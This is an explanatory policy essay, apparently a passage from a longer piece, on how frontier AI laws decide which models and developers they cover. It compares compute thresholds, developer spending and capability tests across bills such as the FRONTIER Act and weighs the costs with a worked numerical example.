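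This is the first half of "filter, then test". By that account, release depends on taking part in the programme, but no score would trigger a ban or extra safeguards. The department would use the results to recommend a permanent system to Congress, which might include licences. Testing before setting a cut-off is reasonable if nobody yet knows where it should be, but until Congress acted again, a model could score alarmingly high on the tests and still be released.

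The FRONTIER Act uses test results even less in deciding coverage. The table gives the tiers in the US House of Representatives text. Revenue and spending are totals over three years, and each tier keeps the duties of the one above it.

| Tier | Conditions | Main duties added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
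| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire a compliance auditor every year; register |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Hire a licensed verifier |

The upper tiers require a developer to meet both conditions, but the second is the developer's size instead of a test result. A large developer must assess whether its models have dangerous capabilities and use the results to decide whether to release them, but the results don't change which tier the developer is in.

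Under the bill, the Under Secretary also "may by regulation increase" the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, but may not lower them. The Under Secretary must consider an increase at least every two years, with the aim of covering the models and developers that pose catastrophic risk and leaving out the rest, taking advances in efficiency into account. But when developers can get the same capabilities from less compute, keeping dangerous models covered may require a lower compute threshold.

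In the example, the Under Secretary could raise the threshold to exempt some of the 44 harmless models above it but could never regulate the four dangerous ones below it. An emergency order must name a model above the compute threshold. It normally also covers models made by modifying the named one, but the Secretary couldn't issue an order against an unrelated model below the threshold unless Congress changed the law.

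The Hawley-Blumenthal bill appears to allow changes to its definition in either direction, but only if Congress approves them by joint resolution. The European Commission can raise or lower its compute threshold without new legislation.

Current federal practice is hard to classify under the six rules. According to ARI (2026), a US advocacy group, the Trump administration is regularly preventing the release of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria". These decisions may rest on compute, test results or something else.

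### The case for compute as a filter

Heim and Koessler think a first filter has to be easy to measure early in a model's life, which rules out capability evaluations. A more precise measure can then determine the costly duties. They point out that other regulation works this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant has passed a certain concentration before it does a full ecological risk assessment. The EU's Digital Services Act requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

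They allow for exceptions. A compute threshold could determine safeguards directly if it were high enough to affect only a few rich companies. As compute becomes a worse guide to risk, they would add other measures, such as capability tests to identify the most capable models and user counts to identify the most widely used ones.

Pistillo and colleagues also treat compute as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". They say the law could require capability evaluations for models above the compute threshold, or use evaluations as another way to bring models under its rules, as designation does in the EU. One reason they give for not relying on tests alone is that there is no standard method, so evaluators can reach different conclusions about the same model.

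Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends the filter as a way to protect small companies. It argues that testing every new model for dangerous abilities would be "a death knell for many startups" and would mean thousands of evaluations of models that are very unlikely to be dangerous. The article accepts that a filter would miss some dangerous models that universal testing would catch. To catch more of them, it suggests also covering models whose capabilities are similar to those of models above the threshold, but calls this "a bit of a fudge". Such a clause could work like the cheap benchmark in the example.

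The article also proposes using test results to move the compute threshold. If tests on the first models of a new size found nothing dangerous, the regulator would raise the threshold to the next size. Fewer models would then be above the threshold, but a model trained two years later with the same compute could have abilities that the earlier ones lacked.

### Objections to compute

When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, he asked whether a threshold should depend on the cost and amount of computation at all, or on a system's actual risks. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that compute looked like a good basis for a threshold when progress came mainly from larger pre-training runs, because regulators could see who was gathering chips and energy and could roughly predict the next model's capabilities. Those advantages shrink if progress comes from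 other methods.

This is a serious objection to using compute alone, but a weaker one to using it as a filter. A filter works as long as most dangerous models are above the threshold, even if most models above it are harmless. It would stop working if small models became the usual source of danger.

Distillation is one way that could happen. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) criticises a counting method that leaves out the compute used to train the "teacher" model. It suggests that policymakers could regulate developers or whole families of models instead of individual ones. A rule for a whole family would cover a small distilled model as well as the larger ones, if the same developer made them all.

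Regulators could also adjust the compute figure for better methods, much as economists adjust prices for inflation. "Effective compute" is the amount a developer would have needed to reach the same performance with an earlier year's methods. Pistillo and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. At that rate, a model trained three years after the base year would need only a sixteenth as much compute for the same performance, so a threshold of 10^26 effective operations would apply to models trained that year with about 6 × 10^24 actual operations or more.

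The calculation depends on a measure of performance, so its result is partly a test result expressed as an amount of compute. Heim and Koessler advise regulators not to use it for now, because researchers haven't agreed on which measure to use or when to apply it. A measure of how well a model predicts text may be a poor guide to dangerous abilities, and developers can manipulate benchmark results.

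### Regulating large developers instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan would mainly use the developer's size to decide whom a rule covers. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development last year or plans to this year. The FRONTIER Act's "large" tier requires the same amount over three years, or about a third as much per year.

They argue that the leading companies change more slowly than their models do, and that generalist officials can follow spending more easily than training methods. A high spending threshold also exempts small firms. If a company tried to split its spending among subsidiaries, courts could use existing doctrines to treat them as one business. The FRONTIER Act addresses this by combining the figures for affiliated companies.

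Some risks also don't come from any single model. A thief could steal a valuable training method, or an employee could sabotage a company's safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a company with two models: a highly capable agent that knows nothing about making biological threats, and a weaker model that has that knowledge. The two could be dangerous together even if neither was dangerous alone, so a trigger that tests each model separately could miss the danger.

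Suppose three of the four dangerous models below the threshold in the example are small versions from the companies that built the largest models. A trigger based on spending would cover those three without a test, but it would miss the fourth if a small firm had made it. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach may be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread far beyond the leading companies, and that they have no very good answer for regulating models behind the frontier.

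They do consider a mixed rule, under which a company that had trained even one model above 10^26 operations would have duties covering all its risky activities, possibly only if it also spent a certain amount. They think this could be a sensible intermediate step. The FRONTIER Act is fairly close to this rule, although many of its duties still concern individual models above the compute threshold.

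### A definition that follows the frontier

Maldonado, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, wants to keep model-based regulation but base it on capability. Her main complaint is that under a compute threshold, two models with identical abilities can face different rules. She adds that covering too many models imposes a "compliance tax" on harmless ones and makes rules meant for exceptional cases less focused. She therefore wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to define a small category of models based on the capabilities relevant to catastrophic risks.

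The proposal doesn't specify which developers would have to test their models. If all of them did, the rule would be "tests alone" with a moving cut-off. In the example, that would require 1,000 tests, and most of the models flagged would be harmless. A capability-based definition could still work well as a second step, after a filter based on compute or a cheap benchmark selects the models to test. The definition would then determine which of them count as frontier models.

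### Different triggers for different duties

Supporters of different triggers often have different duties in mind, and a single law can use several triggers. Testing a model before exempting it makes sense only if the duty takes a lot of work. In the example, testing all 60 models above the threshold takes 14,400 working days and exempts about 42 harmless ones, or about 340 days per harmless model exempted. If the duty is to send the regulator a short notice, having all 60 developers send one takes far less work than testing. If the duty takes thousands of working days, testing first saves a lot of work, though it also exempts 1.6 dangerous models by mistake.

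The table shows how one law could divide the duties. It includes the cheap benchmark for models below the compute threshold.

| Duty | Trigger | Dangerous models affected | Harmless models affected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notify the regulator and secure the weights | Planned compute above the threshold | 16 | 44 |
| Take the full tests | Compute above the threshold, or a high score on the cheap benchmark | 19 | 138 |
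| Add safeguards before release | A high score on the full tests | 17.1 | 6.9 |

Duties such as vetting staff and protecting training methods apply to a whole company, so they could depend on its spending. An order to suspend a model would need a finding about that model.

The FRONTIER Act already divides duties this way to some extent. Compute triggers the basic reports, size triggers the audits, and a finding of imminent danger allows an emergency order. But the Act has no trigger between the last two that requires stronger safeguards when a model scores high on a test.

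Using several triggers makes a law harder to comply with. A developer would have to track its compute, spending and test results, and could dispute the boundary for each. But an error in one measurement would no longer determine all of the developer's obligations. If a test wrongly cleared a dangerous model above the compute threshold, the developer would still have to secure the model's weights.
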